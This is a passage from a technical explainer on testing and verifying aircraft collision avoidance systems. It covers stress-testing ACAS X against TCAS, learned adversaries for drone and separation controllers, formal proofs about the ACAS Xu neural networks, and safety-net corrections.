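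The team discussed these encounters with the ACAS X developers and learned that the problem was already known. It can arise whenever more than two aircraft coordinate in pairs, and the developers of both TCAS and ACAS X were working on it. The search found it without access to the coordination logic, which is good evidence that the method can expose a real design fault in a program whose internal workings are hidden. But Lee and colleagues report that a correction was under way for only this group of NMACs in the two experiments. They attribute the others mainly to unusual flying, pilot delay or a lack of room.

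## ACAS X against TCAS, and searches on drone controllers

The searches described so far tested ACAS X by itself. Someone deciding whether it should replace TCAS has a narrower question, which is whether ACAS X would fail in any encounters where TCAS would not. *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) adapted AST to search for such encounters. The approach is similar to regression testing, in which programmers check whether a new version of a program has faults that the old version lacked.

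The comparison also removes a doubt left by the single-system searches. If the same encounter ends safely under TCAS, an NMAC was avoidable.

Engineers can look for such encounters in two simpler ways. They can run both systems on the same random encounters and keep those in which only ACAS X fails, but almost all of the runs will end without an NMAC. They can also run AST on ACAS X alone and replay the failures on TCAS, but nothing steers that search away from encounters that defeat both systems, such as those with a sudden late manoeuvre, and the engineers would have to discard them afterwards.

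### Two simulators on the same seeds

The differential method runs two simulators in parallel, identical except that the aircraft in one carry ACAS X and those in the other carry TCAS. At each step the search sends the same seed to both, so the pilots receive the same random commands as long as the two systems behave alike. Once the advisories differ, the two runs are no longer exactly the same test, because the aircraft fly differently and the encounter model, which takes the current situation into account, may produce different commands from the same seed.

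When ACAS X is the system under test, the reward has these parts:

- The search receives the bonus R_E if the ACAS X run ends in an NMAC. If it does not, the search loses that run's miss distance.
- It loses R_E if the TCAS run ends in an NMAC. If it does not, the search gains that run's miss distance.
- At every step it receives the log-likelihoods of the disturbances in both runs, added together.

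Suppose the bonus is 1,000 and, for simplicity, likelihood is ignored. If the aircraft have an NMAC under ACAS X but miss by 800 feet under TCAS, the score is 1,800. If both runs end in an NMAC, the bonus and penalty cancel and the score is 0. If the aircraft miss by 600 feet under ACAS X and 800 feet under TCAS, the score is 200, so a pair of safe runs can score higher than a pair of NMACs.

Finding encounters where ACAS X fails but TCAS does not is harder than finding any ACAS X failure. Whatever makes an encounter difficult for ACAS X, such as a short warning or a fast climb, usually makes it difficult for TCAS too. The differences in the two systems' logic matter in only a few encounters, and because ACAS X is safer overall, it does worse than TCAS in even fewer.

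Ordinary AST ranks failures by likelihood alone. Here the TCAS miss distance also counts and can outweigh likelihood, so the top-ranked encounter is not necessarily the most likely one. The densities that Lee and colleagues give for their ACAS X examples range from 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ to 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, a difference of 35 in log-likelihood, or about 70 if both runs contribute equally. If the search measures distance in feet, as the published plots do, 70 feet of extra clearance under TCAS would cancel even the larger difference.

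### Results in both directions

The team compared Run 15 of ACAS Xa, a later version than the one in the earlier searches, with version 7.1 of TCAS. Each encounter had two aircraft, with the same sensors and pilots as before, no noise, and fixed delays of five and three seconds. The team heavily penalized runs in which a pilot accelerated hard against an advisory, because the ACAS X developers already knew about NMACs of that kind and wanted to see others.

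The search took three hours on one processor for each starting encounter, twice as long as ordinary AST, and returned the ten highest-scoring runs. Searching 2,700 encounters would take 8,100 hours, or about 11 months, on a single processor. The team later repeated the experiment with the systems' roles swapped.

| | ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | TCAS fails, ACAS X does not |
|---|---|---|
| Starting encounters searched | 2,700 | 2,700 |
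| Runs returned | 27,000 | 27,000 |
| Returned runs with an NMAC | 28 | 39 |
| Starting encounters that produced them | 10 | 22 |

Only 0.4% of starting encounters led to ACAS X failing while TCAS succeeded, compared with 18% that led to a failure in the single-system search. The new version of ACAS X and the penalty probably explain part of that drop, but much of it must come from the added requirement that TCAS succeed.

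### ACAS X at high vertical rates

In one encounter that ended in an NMAC only under ACAS X, one aircraft was climbing and the other descending towards it, each at more than 70 feet per second. Eight seconds in, aircraft 2 stopped turning away from aircraft 1 and began turning towards it. Shortly afterwards, ACAS X issued advisories for the descending aircraft to stop descending and the climbing one to stop climbing.

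Neither aircraft could level off in time. An aircraft moving vertically at 70 feet per second covers 350 feet during the pilot's five-second delay. Levelling off at a quarter of *g* then takes almost nine seconds and another 300 feet. Two such aircraft use up about 1,300 feet of vertical separation before both are level.

The aircraft crossed in altitude, and ACAS X then strengthened its advisories without changing their direction. It instructed the aircraft now below to climb and the one now above to descend. The pilots complied, and the NMAC occurred at 40 seconds. Under TCAS, the aircraft received no advisories and passed without an NMAC.

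Lee and colleagues connect this failure with ACAS X's tendency to alert late, although strengthening the advisories after the crossing also did harm. Timing is more clearly the cause in another of their examples. One aircraft flew roughly straight and level while the other turned and climbed at more than 80 feet per second. ACAS X advised the climbing aircraft to level off, but too late to prevent an NMAC at 45 seconds. With TCAS, both aircraft received advisories earlier and passed safely.

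A third example involved turns alone. The aircraft began heading away from each other but turning towards each other, and then tightened their turns. ACAS X advised them to cross in altitude nine seconds before the NMAC, which was too late. TCAS again alerted earlier. However, it is unclear how two aircraft would have reached those starting positions, so this failure may begin in a state that doesn't occur in real traffic.

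### A triple altitude crossing under TCAS

The failures of TCAS mostly had another cause. In one, the aircraft approached almost head-on at nearly the same altitude, and TCAS kept giving advice that was out of date by the time the pilots acted on it:

1. At 17 seconds, aircraft 2 changed its vertical rate. TCAS issued its first advisories just as the aircraft crossed in altitude.
2. Because the aircraft had swapped positions, obeying the advisories brought them closer together. TCAS reversed both advisories.
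3. The pilots took three seconds to respond to the reversal. Before they did, the aircraft crossed again.
4. The reversed advisories were now wrong as well. The pilots followed them into a third crossing, and the NMAC came at 40 seconds.

ACAS X advised the aircraft to cross slightly earlier and did not change the advisory, and they passed safely. Lee and colleagues suggest that better tracking may have helped. Both systems estimate the other aircraft's vertical rate from altitude reports rounded to the nearest 25 feet, and the estimate lags when the rate changes suddenly, as the rate did here just before the first advisories. ACAS X uses a more sophisticated filter than TCAS, with less lag and error. The team did not test this explanation by giving both systems the same tracker.

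Three of the four TCAS failures the team describes in detail include a reversal. In one of those three, the original advisory would probably have worked if TCAS had kept it. In the fourth failure, the aircraft crossed horizontally and TCAS cleared its advisories, but the aircraft continued turning and met a second time.

### Why fewer alerts can mean later alerts

An early alert leaves more time to manoeuvre, but many early alerts are unnecessary because the aircraft would have passed safely anyway. Waiting reveals how the encounter develops. Katz and colleagues show this in a simplified version of the ACAS X table. When two level aircraft are at nearly the same altitude and some way from their closest approach, the best choice is to wait, because it is still unclear which aircraft will end up above the other.

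A calculation with invented figures shows how the optimisation reaches that choice. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a collision and 0.01 for an advisory, and that one encounter in ten remains dangerous five seconds from now.

- **Alert now.** Every encounter incurs the cost of an advisory, and the chance of a collision falls to 0.1%. The expected cost is 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011.
- **Wait five seconds.** Nine encounters in ten resolve themselves and cost nothing. In the tenth, the system alerts late, with a 3% chance of a collision. The expected cost is 0.1 × (0.01 + 0.03) = 0.004.

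The table therefore waits. Compared with alerting at once, waiting produces a tenth as many advisories but raises the overall chance of a collision from 0.1% to 0.3%, and every collision follows a late alert. If waiting raised the chance of a collision in the dangerous cases to 30%, the expected penalty for waiting would be 0.031 and the table would alert at once.

The ACAS X table includes the vertical rates of both aircraft, so it partly accounts for fast climbs and descents, but it contains much less information about turns. This may be why the published failures involve turns, either alone or combined with high vertical rates.

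Accepting some encounters in which only ACAS X fails is still a good trade if they are rare enough. ACAS X alerted about half as often as TCAS on one large set of simulated encounters, and random simulation also shows that it has a lower overall NMAC rate. Lee and colleagues judged that all of the encounters in which only ACAS X failed were operationally rare.

### Why 39 to 28 is not a ratio of risks

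The search found 39% more failing runs for TCAS than for ACAS X. Lee and colleagues call this reassuring because ACAS X was also safer in the random simulations, but the search cannot measure how much safer it is.

Each returned run counts once, however likely it is, but the densities of the examples differ by many orders of magnitude, so one common failure could matter more than all the others combined. Several runs may also be small variations on a single encounter, because the search returned up to ten for each starting state. Counting starting encounters instead changes the ratio from 1.4 to 2.2. Both counts leave out encounters in which both systems fail, although these add to the risk of flying with either one.

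These searches do not firmly establish even the direction of the difference. If a search were equally likely to succeed in either direction, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would occur about one time in 20. Random simulation, where encounters occur at the frequencies in the model, provides stronger evidence that ACAS X is safer.

The absence of sensor noise and the fixed pilot delays also limit the comparison. In the triple crossing, the outcome depended on the timing of the pilots' responses relative to the aircraft's altitude changes, and a response one second earlier might have prevented it. ACAS X was designed to handle uncertain measurements, so a test with perfect ones may miss some of its advantage. Stroeve, a researcher at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, argues more broadly that validation studies of collision avoidance have allowed too little for sensor errors and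 for differences in how pilots respond.

### A search on the small-drone version of ACAS X

For drones, researchers changed both the definition of failure and the search algorithm. The standard NMAC distances suit crewed aircraft, but two small drones can pass 400 feet apart without danger. Lipkis, Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS sXu in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*, a 2022 study by NASA and Johns Hopkins University. They counted a failure when two aircraft came within 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically, a volume almost 700 times smaller than the standard NMAC volume.

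ACAS sXu can advise turns as well as climbs and descents. The team replaced the adversary's Monte Carlo tree search with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a neural network by reinforcement learning. The network takes the simulated situation as input and outputs the next disturbance. Training repeatedly makes the network more likely to choose disturbances that earned more reward than expected, and PPO limits the size of each change to the network so that one misleading batch of runs cannot undo earlier progress. Unlike a search over unrelated seeds, the network can make a promising turn slightly tighter and apply what worked in one situation to similar ones.

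Lipkis and colleagues report that PPO significantly improved on tree search and that AST was very effective at finding failures, including when they varied the dynamics of the aircraft and the coordination between aircraft. Their abstract does not quantify the improvement or name the high-level categories of failure it mentions. They used AST partly because independent testers are supposed to find problems that the developers did not foresee, which is harder if the testers must first know where to look.

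*Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023), a later NASA study, tested ACAS sXu on simulated multirotor drones. A learned adversary controlled the drones' turn rate, vertical rate and forward acceleration, and the drones complied with advisories after one second. The adversary produced a failure in 97% of its attempts. Like the find rates for ACAS Xa, this does not measure how often the system fails in service. One example, labelled a "freeze failure", shows two drones passing 183 feet apart, which is well outside the team's own failure limit.

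Lipkis and Agogino also use such an adversary to estimate a failure rate, through importance sampling. They mix the adversary's choices with ordinary random disturbances and weight each run by its probability under ordinary conditions divided by its probability under the mixture. They tried this on a toy runway problem with a known failure probability of about 4.0 × 10⁻¹³, for which plain random sampling would need about 2.5 trillion runs on average to find one failure. After training on 25,000 samples and drawing another 10 million, they estimated the probability at 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, with a standard error of 1.4 × 10⁻¹³. The estimate is consistent with the true value but imprecise, and the problem is far simpler than a drone encounter.

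The weights in such an estimate can be unstable, because a few runs with very large weights may dominate the result. In *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino (2025) use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which generates new samples by randomly changing earlier ones. Their 2023 slides describe starting from failures that the adversary has found and resampling around them, which yields many different failures instead of just the most likely one.

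### Several controllers and several adversaries

In all the ACAS X searches, every aircraft carried the system under test, and the search varied the pilots' commands. In *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance* (2023), Guo, Brittain and Wei instead had some aircraft follow the controller being tested while learned adversaries flew the others.

The controller was a neural network that kept aircraft apart by advising them to change speed. It acts earlier than a collision avoidance system, at the stage that air traffic controllers now handle. The simulated airspace had two routes that crossed once, and 30 Airbus A320s entered it at intervals of four to six minutes. All aircraft had to stay on their routes, and every 12 seconds each adversary could slow down, speed up or hold its speed.

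During training, the adversaries shared one PPO network so that each could learn from the others' experience. They then acted separately. Their reward was highest when another aircraft was within three nautical miles and fell to zero at ten. A "conflict" is therefore a loss of separation, which is far less serious than an NMAC. Unlike AST's reward, this one had no likelihood term, so the search favoured frequent conflicts regardless of how plausible the adversaries' behaviour was.

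Guo and colleagues counted the aircraft that had a conflict in each episode, averaged over 200 episodes, and compared the learned adversaries with aircraft that changed speed at random.

| Adversaries | All conflicts, learned | All conflicts, random | Between two controlled aircraft, learned | Between two controlled aircraft, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.02 | 1.20 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 3.89 | 2.12 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
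| 5 | 5.30 | 5.20 | 0.17 | 0.27 |

Learning raised the number of failures by 70% to 80% with one or two adversaries, but made almost no difference with five. The last two columns concern conflicts in which neither aircraft was an adversary, so the controller was flying both. An adversary can cause such a conflict indirectly, for example by making one controlled aircraft slow down in front of another. These failures cannot appear in a test with only one controlled aircraft. Learning made them more common with two adversaries and less common with five.

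The team then added aircraft that had lost communication and held their speed. The learned adversaries caused more conflicts than random ones in 11 of the 12 combinations tested. With five adversaries, adding one such aircraft raised the total for learned adversaries from 5.30 to 9.11, while the total for random ones rose from 5.20 to 5.56. Most of the extra failures were between adversaries and controlled aircraft and did not directly involve the aircraft that had lost communication. A difference in how well training went in the two experiments is therefore a more likely explanation than the added aircraft, and it would also explain the poor result with five adversaries in the table.

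Guo and colleagues also removed the adversaries and searched over the aircraft's speed limits instead. They used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and picks the next setting based on both the predicted number of failures and the uncertainty of that prediction. When the search could change only the minimum speed, the worst setting gave 1.60 failed aircraft per episode, compared with 1.00 for random settings. When it could also change the maximum speed, the worst setting gave 5.40, compared with 2.60 for random settings. Although every aircraft was following the controller, about as many failed as with five adversaries and the normal speed limits, where the average was 5.30. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because 5.40 is the worst result from a search and 5.30 is an average for one setup, but they suggest that this controller depends heavily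 on the available speed range.

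## The neural network version of ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for large drones, can advise turns, but its table of turn advisories is too big for aircraft computers. The table has an entry for every combination of distance, angle, speed and time, so each extra variable multiplies its size. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) put the table at more than 2 GB even after engineers reduced it by a factor of about 180, and estimate that running it would take at least 4 GB of memory. A recent flight management computer has 512 MB.

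In 2016 Kyle Julian, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues proposed replacing the table with neural networks about a thousandth of its size. These networks have since become a standard test problem for methods of proving properties of neural networks. They are an early research prototype, separate from the version of ACAS Xu that standards bodies published requirements for in 2020, so a collision found in them is not a fault in that system.

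### From one table to 45 networks

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, describe the prototype's inputs. Five of them go into a network as numbers:

- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the angle to the intruder, measured from the drone's nose
- the intruder's heading relative to the drone's
- the drone's speed
- the intruder's speed

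Two further inputs, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, determine which network runs. The previous advisory has five possible values and the time has nine settings between 0 and 100 seconds, so there are 45 networks. If the previous advisory was a weak left turn and 12 seconds remain, the system runs the network for "weak left, 10 seconds", the nearest setting. When both aircraft are at the same altitude, the time is fixed at zero, so only five of the networks are used.

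Each network has six layers of 50 neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, then passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. This rule is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The last layer has five outputs, one for each possible advisory: clear of conflict, a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second. Once a second, the system issues the advisory with the lowest output. The 45 networks together contain about 600,000 weights and other constants, which take up a little over 2 MB at four bytes each.

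Compression on this scale introduces errors. The ACAS X tables were not public, so Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, built two open-source imitations, HorizontalCAS (HCAS) for turns and VerticalCAS (VCAS) for climbs and descents. In training, they penalised an error at least 40 times more heavily if it could change which advisory scored best. Their VCAS networks shrink a 1.22 GB table to 103 KB and give the table's advisory 94.9% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure whether any of the differing advisories leads to a collision.

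### Checking one output at a time

The earliest proofs about the ACAS Xu networks concerned single outputs. In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a program that can prove a statement about a network for every input in a given range. They applied it to ten properties that the ACAS Xu networks should have. One is that the network must advise a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the drone.

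Reluplex relies on each neuron being either on, passing its sum along, or off, giving zero. Once you know which neurons are on, the network is a set of linear equations, and a standard method for linear problems can find any input that breaks the property. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so the program has to rule out most of them without examining each one. Some of the original checks took days, and some never finished.

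The tools have since become much faster. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* on a contest that includes the same ten properties. The contest applied four of them to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, making 186 checks, and gave each tool 116 seconds per check. Three of the 13 tools settled all 186. The leading tools calculate upper and lower limits on the outputs for a whole range of inputs at once, then split the problem into smaller cases wherever the limits are too loose to give an answer.

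The network passed 139 of the 186 settled checks, and in the other 47 some input breaks the property. The organisers could confirm such an input by running the network on it. A claim that no such input exists is harder to check, and Ladner and colleagues' longer-term goals include proofs that another program could verify. Checking the answers matters in practice because three of the tools incurred penalties on the ACAS Xu checks for wrong or unsupported answers.

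Even a network that passed all its checks could let two aircraft collide. Suppose a network alternates every second between advising a weak left turn and a weak right turn. It satisfies the rule about an intruder straight ahead, because it always advises a turn, yet the drone flies almost straight into the intruder. Like any open-loop test, the rule covers only one output at a time. Julian and Kochenderfer call such properties sanity checks. A network that breaks a property also does not necessarily cause a collision, because a later advisory may correct the mistake.

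### Working backwards from a near collision

Bak and Tran set out to prove that the 45 networks keep aircraft apart in closed loop. They made the controller's task as easy as they could. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the drone follows each advisory instantly and exactly. The drone also keeps a constant speed, and it flies straight when the advisory is "clear of conflict". A real system would face harder conditions, but it should at least be safe under these.

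An encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (about ten nautical miles) apart, which is the networks' maximum range. The encounter is unsafe if at any one-second check the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no vertical separation. The drone's speed ranges from 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder's from 0 to 1,200.

Almost all encounters end safely, so Bak and Tran start from the near collisions and work backwards, a method called backreachability:

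1. They divide all the unsafe states into small cells. Only relative positions matter, so they fix the intruder at one point, flying east, and vary the drone's position and heading and both speeds. Each cell also has a last advisory, such as "weak right", and a label for whether the aircraft stay at the same altitude or are converging vertically.
2. For one cell, they compute every state the aircraft could have been in one second earlier, given a weak right turn during that second. The equations of motion are linear within each second, so this calculation is exact.
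3. The drone would have made that turn only if a network had advised it. They therefore run the networks on the earlier states and keep those where the output is "weak right". They do this five times, because each possible advisory before that one selects a different network.
4. If any remaining state has the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, the method has found a complete path from a valid start to a near collision. If no states remain, nothing can lead to that cell. Otherwise they repeat steps 2 and 3 for the second before.

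If every cell runs out of earlier states, no encounter can end in a near collision. Bak and Tran's first grid had 1,267,200 cells to check. The checks are independent, so they can run on many processors at once.

### Rounding the inputs

Step 3 is difficult because even a small cell contains infinitely many states, and the network might give different advisories for two that lie close together. Bak and Tran address this by changing the system slightly. They quantise the state before the network runs, rounding it to a grid with initial steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. The aircraft still move continuously, but the network receives only grid values, so one run determines the advisory for every state that rounds to the same point. The method does not use the network's internal structure, so it works for a network of any size or type.

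A proof applies only to the rounded system, so the original networks could still cause a collision between the grid points. A collision in the rounded system may also not happen in the original, so Bak and Tran take a starting state from the path they found and simulate the original networks from there without rounding. If the aircraft come too close, the original system fails too. Otherwise, the researchers halve one of the grid steps and search again.

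This process must end with either a proof for the rounded system or a real collision in the original. Suppose the original system has a small ball of starting states that all receive the same sequence of advisories and all end in a near collision. Those advisories carry the ball into a region of some definite size among the unsafe states. As the cells shrink, one eventually fits entirely inside that region, and every path traced back from it leads to a start that actually ends in a near collision. If the bad starts are isolated points, the argument holds only because computers store numbers with finite precision, and the refinement could take far too long to be practical.

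### Four collisions under ideal conditions

The attempted proof failed. On a server with 128 virtual processors, it usually took less than a minute to find a path that also ended in a near collision under the original networks. Bak and Tran describe four encounters in detail, two from this first run and two from later searches that restricted the speeds.

| Encounter | Drone's speed (ft/s) | Intruder's speed (ft/s) | Vertical situation | Duration (s) | Final horizontal separation (ft) |
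|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 140 | 1,113 | Same altitude | 58 | 309 |
| Tail chase | 114 | 1,100 | Same altitude | 61 | 254 |
| Fast drone | 964 | 1,198 | Converging | 75 | 499 |
| Slow intruder | 111 | 390 | Same altitude | 159 | Under 500 |

In the crossing case, the intruder approaches from ahead and to the left. The network advises a right turn as soon as the intruder comes within range. The drone turns through 102 degrees, until it is flying in almost the same direction as the intruder, which catches up from behind. Bak and Tran suggest giving the networks a longer range so that the turn can begin earlier, or adding a "do not turn" advisory. But the drone had time to get clear. It covers about 8,000 feet in 58 seconds, and a calculation from the published starting values indicates that a left turn at the same rate would have kept the aircraft more than 2,500 feet apart, so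 the direction of the turn mattered at least as much as its timing.

In the tail chase encounter, the controller causes the collision. The intruder comes from behind, and the drone is already moving away from its path. If neither aircraft turned, they would pass about 4,300 feet apart, going by the published positions and speeds. At 54,500 feet the network advises a right turn, and it keeps advising right turns until the drone is back in front of the intruder. Engineers usually judge a collision avoidance system by comparing the number of near mid-air collisions in simulation with and without it. As Bak and Tran point out, a system can do well on this measure and still cause some collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

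The fast-drone encounter is much closer to the limit. The paths cross at about a right angle, and the aircraft lose vertical separation after 75 seconds. They are then 498.5 feet apart, 1.5 feet less than the definition of safe requires. Bak and Tran think the drone could have kept a safe distance by ending its right turn a few seconds earlier.

The failure in the slow-intruder encounter appears to come from how the networks represent angles. The bearing runs from −180 to 180 degrees, so when an intruder crosses directly behind the drone, the bearing jumps from one extreme to the other although the aircraft have hardly moved. Near the end of this encounter, the advisory changes from weak left to strong right at such a jump, and Bak and Tran consider the jump the likely cause. Christensen and colleagues suspect that the same discontinuity causes errors in the HCAS networks. They propose supplying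 the sine and cosine of each angle instead, which change smoothly all the way round.

According to Christensen and colleagues, the standards for ACAS Xa and Xu limit aircraft ground speed to 600 knots, or about 1,013 feet per second. The intruder is faster than that in every encounter except the last. All four encounters are still within the range on which the researchers trained the prototype, so they count as failures of the prototype. The slow-intruder encounter, with the drone at 66 knots and the intruder at 231, is the most relevant to a drone in ordinary airspace.

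### What random simulation missed

Bak and Tran also ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters under the same ideal conditions. With both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch averaged 17 near collisions, or about one in 88,000 encounters. With the aircraft converging vertically, the average was lower, at 0.07, or about one in 21 million, because a near collision then also requires the aircraft to be close in altitude at the moment they are close horizontally. Bak and Tran drew the starting states and speeds uniformly from the whole permitted range, so these are not rates for real traffic.

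Random sampling showed that the networks were unsafe at equal altitudes, but it found only one kind of failure, involving a slow drone and a very fast intruder. In 150 million same-altitude encounters, every failure had an intruder flying at least 928 feet per second and a drone flying at most 452. The backward search found same-altitude failures with an intruder at 390 feet per second and with a drone at 882. An engineer relying on the random runs might have concluded that the fault disappears at moderate intruder speeds.

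An earlier evaluation of the compressed networks, which used realistic manoeuvres and sensor noise, estimated that about one in 10,000 encounters would lead to a near mid-air collision. Noise or the other pilot may have caused some of those near-collisions, whereas only the controller can be at fault in the four encounters above.

### Where the proof succeeded

Most of the early failures involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried requiring the drone to be fast. They proved the rounded system safe when the drone's speed was between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and the intruder's was still anywhere from 0 to 1,200. The proof used a finer grid, with steps of 250 feet and 50 feet per second, and checking its 3.7 million cases took 32 minutes. When they lowered the drone's speed range to 950–1,000 feet per second, the proof failed, and refining the grid led to the fast-drone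 encounter in the table.

The restriction leaves the result with little practical use, because 1,000 feet per second is 592 knots and nearly all of the proved range lies above the 600-knot limit in the standards. The proof also checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at these speeds can close by up to 2,400 feet in that time, so they could pass through the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran note that enlarging the sets of states would extend the method to continuous time.

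They proved the rounded system safe in one narrow case at more ordinary speeds, with the drone fixed at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185. The proof took about a minute. The collisions therefore depend heavily on the combination of speeds, and a proof at one pair of speeds is little evidence of safety at another.

### Other proofs in closed loop

Julian and Kochenderfer had earlier used those same two speeds to analyse HCAS, working forwards instead of backwards. They divided the possible states into small cells and used verification tools to find every advisory the network might give in each cell. From these they worked out every cell the aircraft could enter next. The calculation covers every state the real system can reach and may include others, so if it never reaches a near mid-air collision, the real system can't either.

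They used this method to prove both HCAS and VCAS safe within set limits on how sharply the aircraft could manoeuvre. When they relaxed those limits, some encounters became potentially unsafe. The proofs apply to the actual networks, without rounding, and can allow for pilot delay and sensor error, which Bak and Tran left out. However, the HCAS networks are smaller than the ACAS Xu ones, and the aircraft speeds are fixed. Working forwards with overestimates is also a poor way to find failures, because a path that reaches a collision may exist only in the overestimate.

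The backward method also took less computing time. The HCAS analysis took 227 processor-hours for 74 million cells. For the same speeds, the backward method took 61 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors, which is about two processor-hours, or roughly a hundredth as much.

Proofs of this kind usually cover an encounter for a limited time. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) aim to prove safety over unlimited time. They start from a control envelope, a set of rules that define which actions are acceptable in each state without choosing among them. For a car following another, the envelope might always allow full braking but allow acceleration only when the gap is large enough. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for proving properties of programs that control moving objects, and researchers have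 already used it to prove envelopes safe for several systems, including ACAS X.

The remaining step after proving an envelope is to show that the network always chooses an action the envelope allows. This property concerns single outputs, so tools like Reluplex can help check it. Unlike the ten original properties, the rule comes from a proof about the aircraft's motion, and a network that obeys it has the envelope's guarantee. Such rules usually involve squares and products of variables, which the standard tools can't handle, so Teuber and colleagues wrote software that splits each check into simpler linear ones.

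For networks that advise climbs and descents, Teuber and colleagues proved safety for unlimited time in some scenarios. In others the proof failed, and their software listed every region of states in which the network breaks the envelope's rule. This complete list is more useful to a developer than a single collision, for example for deciding where to retrain the network or hand control to a fallback. But a network may break the rule and still avoid the other aircraft, so a listed region is not in itself evidence of a collision. The encounters that Bak and Tran replayed are stronger evidence of danger, though they cover only isolated cases.

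### Correcting the network in flight

A safety net is a list, carried on the aircraft, that corrects the network's known mistakes. Engineers run the network on every point of the original table and store the correct advisory wherever the two disagree. In flight, the software checks the list first and returns the stored advisory if the current state is there. Otherwise, it runs the network. The combination agrees with the table at every point, however poor the network is, but a worse network needs a longer list.

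A 2021 version covered the ACAS Xu turn advisories for aircraft at the same altitude, with both speeds fixed. Its developers used verification tools to check whether the network agreed with the table throughout each of 304,000 small regions, and it did in about 95% of them. The stored corrections took less than 0.2 MB, while the networks took more than 120 MB.

In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues, a team at the German Aerospace Center, published the first systematic study of how to keep the total small. They trained networks of many shapes for HCAS and VCAS and counted the errors of each. Three to five layers with 50 to 100 neurons each worked best. It also helped to train the networks to pick the best advisory instead of reproducing the table's score for every advisory, which for small networks reduced the number of corrections at least tenfold. The final nets had these sizes:

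| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points where the network matches the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of all networks | 3.2 MB | 1.4 MB |
| Size of all corrections | 1.5 MB | 221.4 MB |
| Total | 4.8 MB | 222.8 MB |

Both would fit in a 512 MB flight computer. Looking up one advisory took less than 0.1 milliseconds on a desktop computer, within the one second available, but the team did not time it on aircraft hardware.

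Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4 GB needed for an ACAS Xu table, a reduction of almost a thousandfold for HCAS and about twentyfold for VCAS. This overstates the reduction, because HCAS and VCAS are much simpler than ACAS Xu and have smaller tables. The VCAS table that Julian and Kochenderfer compressed was 1.22 GB, less than six times the size of the VCAS net. The nets also return only an advisory, so the fair comparison is with a plain list that stores the best advisory at each point in one byte. Such a list would take about 2 MB for HCAS and 35 MB for VCAS, less than the nets. The team estimates that a more compact format for the corrections would shrink the VCAS net to about 20 MB, slightly smaller than the plain list.

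They say the sizes do not carry over to a certified ACAS X. HCAS fixes both speeds at 200 feet per second, and the full range of conditions would give about 1.2 billion points for each ACAS Xu network instead of 53,792. A realistic safety net would be far larger, and nobody yet knows whether it would fit.

The guarantee has two further limits. It holds only at the table's points, and the software rounds every state in between to the nearest point, whereas the original tables blend the scores of neighbouring points. It also ensures only that the network agrees with the table, not that aircraft stay separated. Table-based versions of ACAS X had near mid-air collisions in the stress tests, and a perfect copy would have the same ones. The rounding does make the software well suited to Bak and Tran's method, because a proof about the rounded system would apply to the software used in flight, and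 the gap between the rounded and original networks would no longer matter.

Other remedies override an advisory based on its predicted consequences, whether or not it matches a table. Julian and Kochenderfer found that adding penalties to some advisories during flight could restore a safety guarantee that the networks alone did not provide. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on a real aircraft of software that supervises a human or automated pilot. The software continually predicts whether a prepared backup manoeuvre could still keep the aircraft within its limits. As the margin for doing so shrinks, it blends more of the backup manoeuvre into the pilot's commands, until it takes over completely if necessary.

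In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the software kept a modified F-16 fighter within limits on acceleration, altitude and area, even when the pilot tried to break them. Those limits were fixed, whereas in collision avoidance the safety of a backup manoeuvre depends on what the other aircraft does next. The supervisor would therefore need its own assumptions about the other aircraft, and its guarantee would hold only while that aircraft behaved as assumed.

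## How aircraft collision avoidance is approved

Regulators accept a collision avoidance system mainly on evidence from random simulation, flight tests and software checks. Searches and mathematical proofs help the designers find faults before the system is accepted. ACAS Xa has been through the whole process, from the first optimised tables to a published standard.

### Who decides what

The FAA funded the development of ACAS X but shared decisions about its design. In the US, the standards organisation RTCA runs committees in which regulators, avionics makers, aircraft operators, and pilots' and controllers' unions agree on what a system must do. EUROCAE does the same in Europe, and the two usually publish their standards jointly. According to Katz and colleagues, the design team reports its safety and alerting figures to these committees throughout development, and outside groups often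 run their own evaluations. Aviation authorities then decide which systems aircraft may use.

| Decision | Who makes it | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
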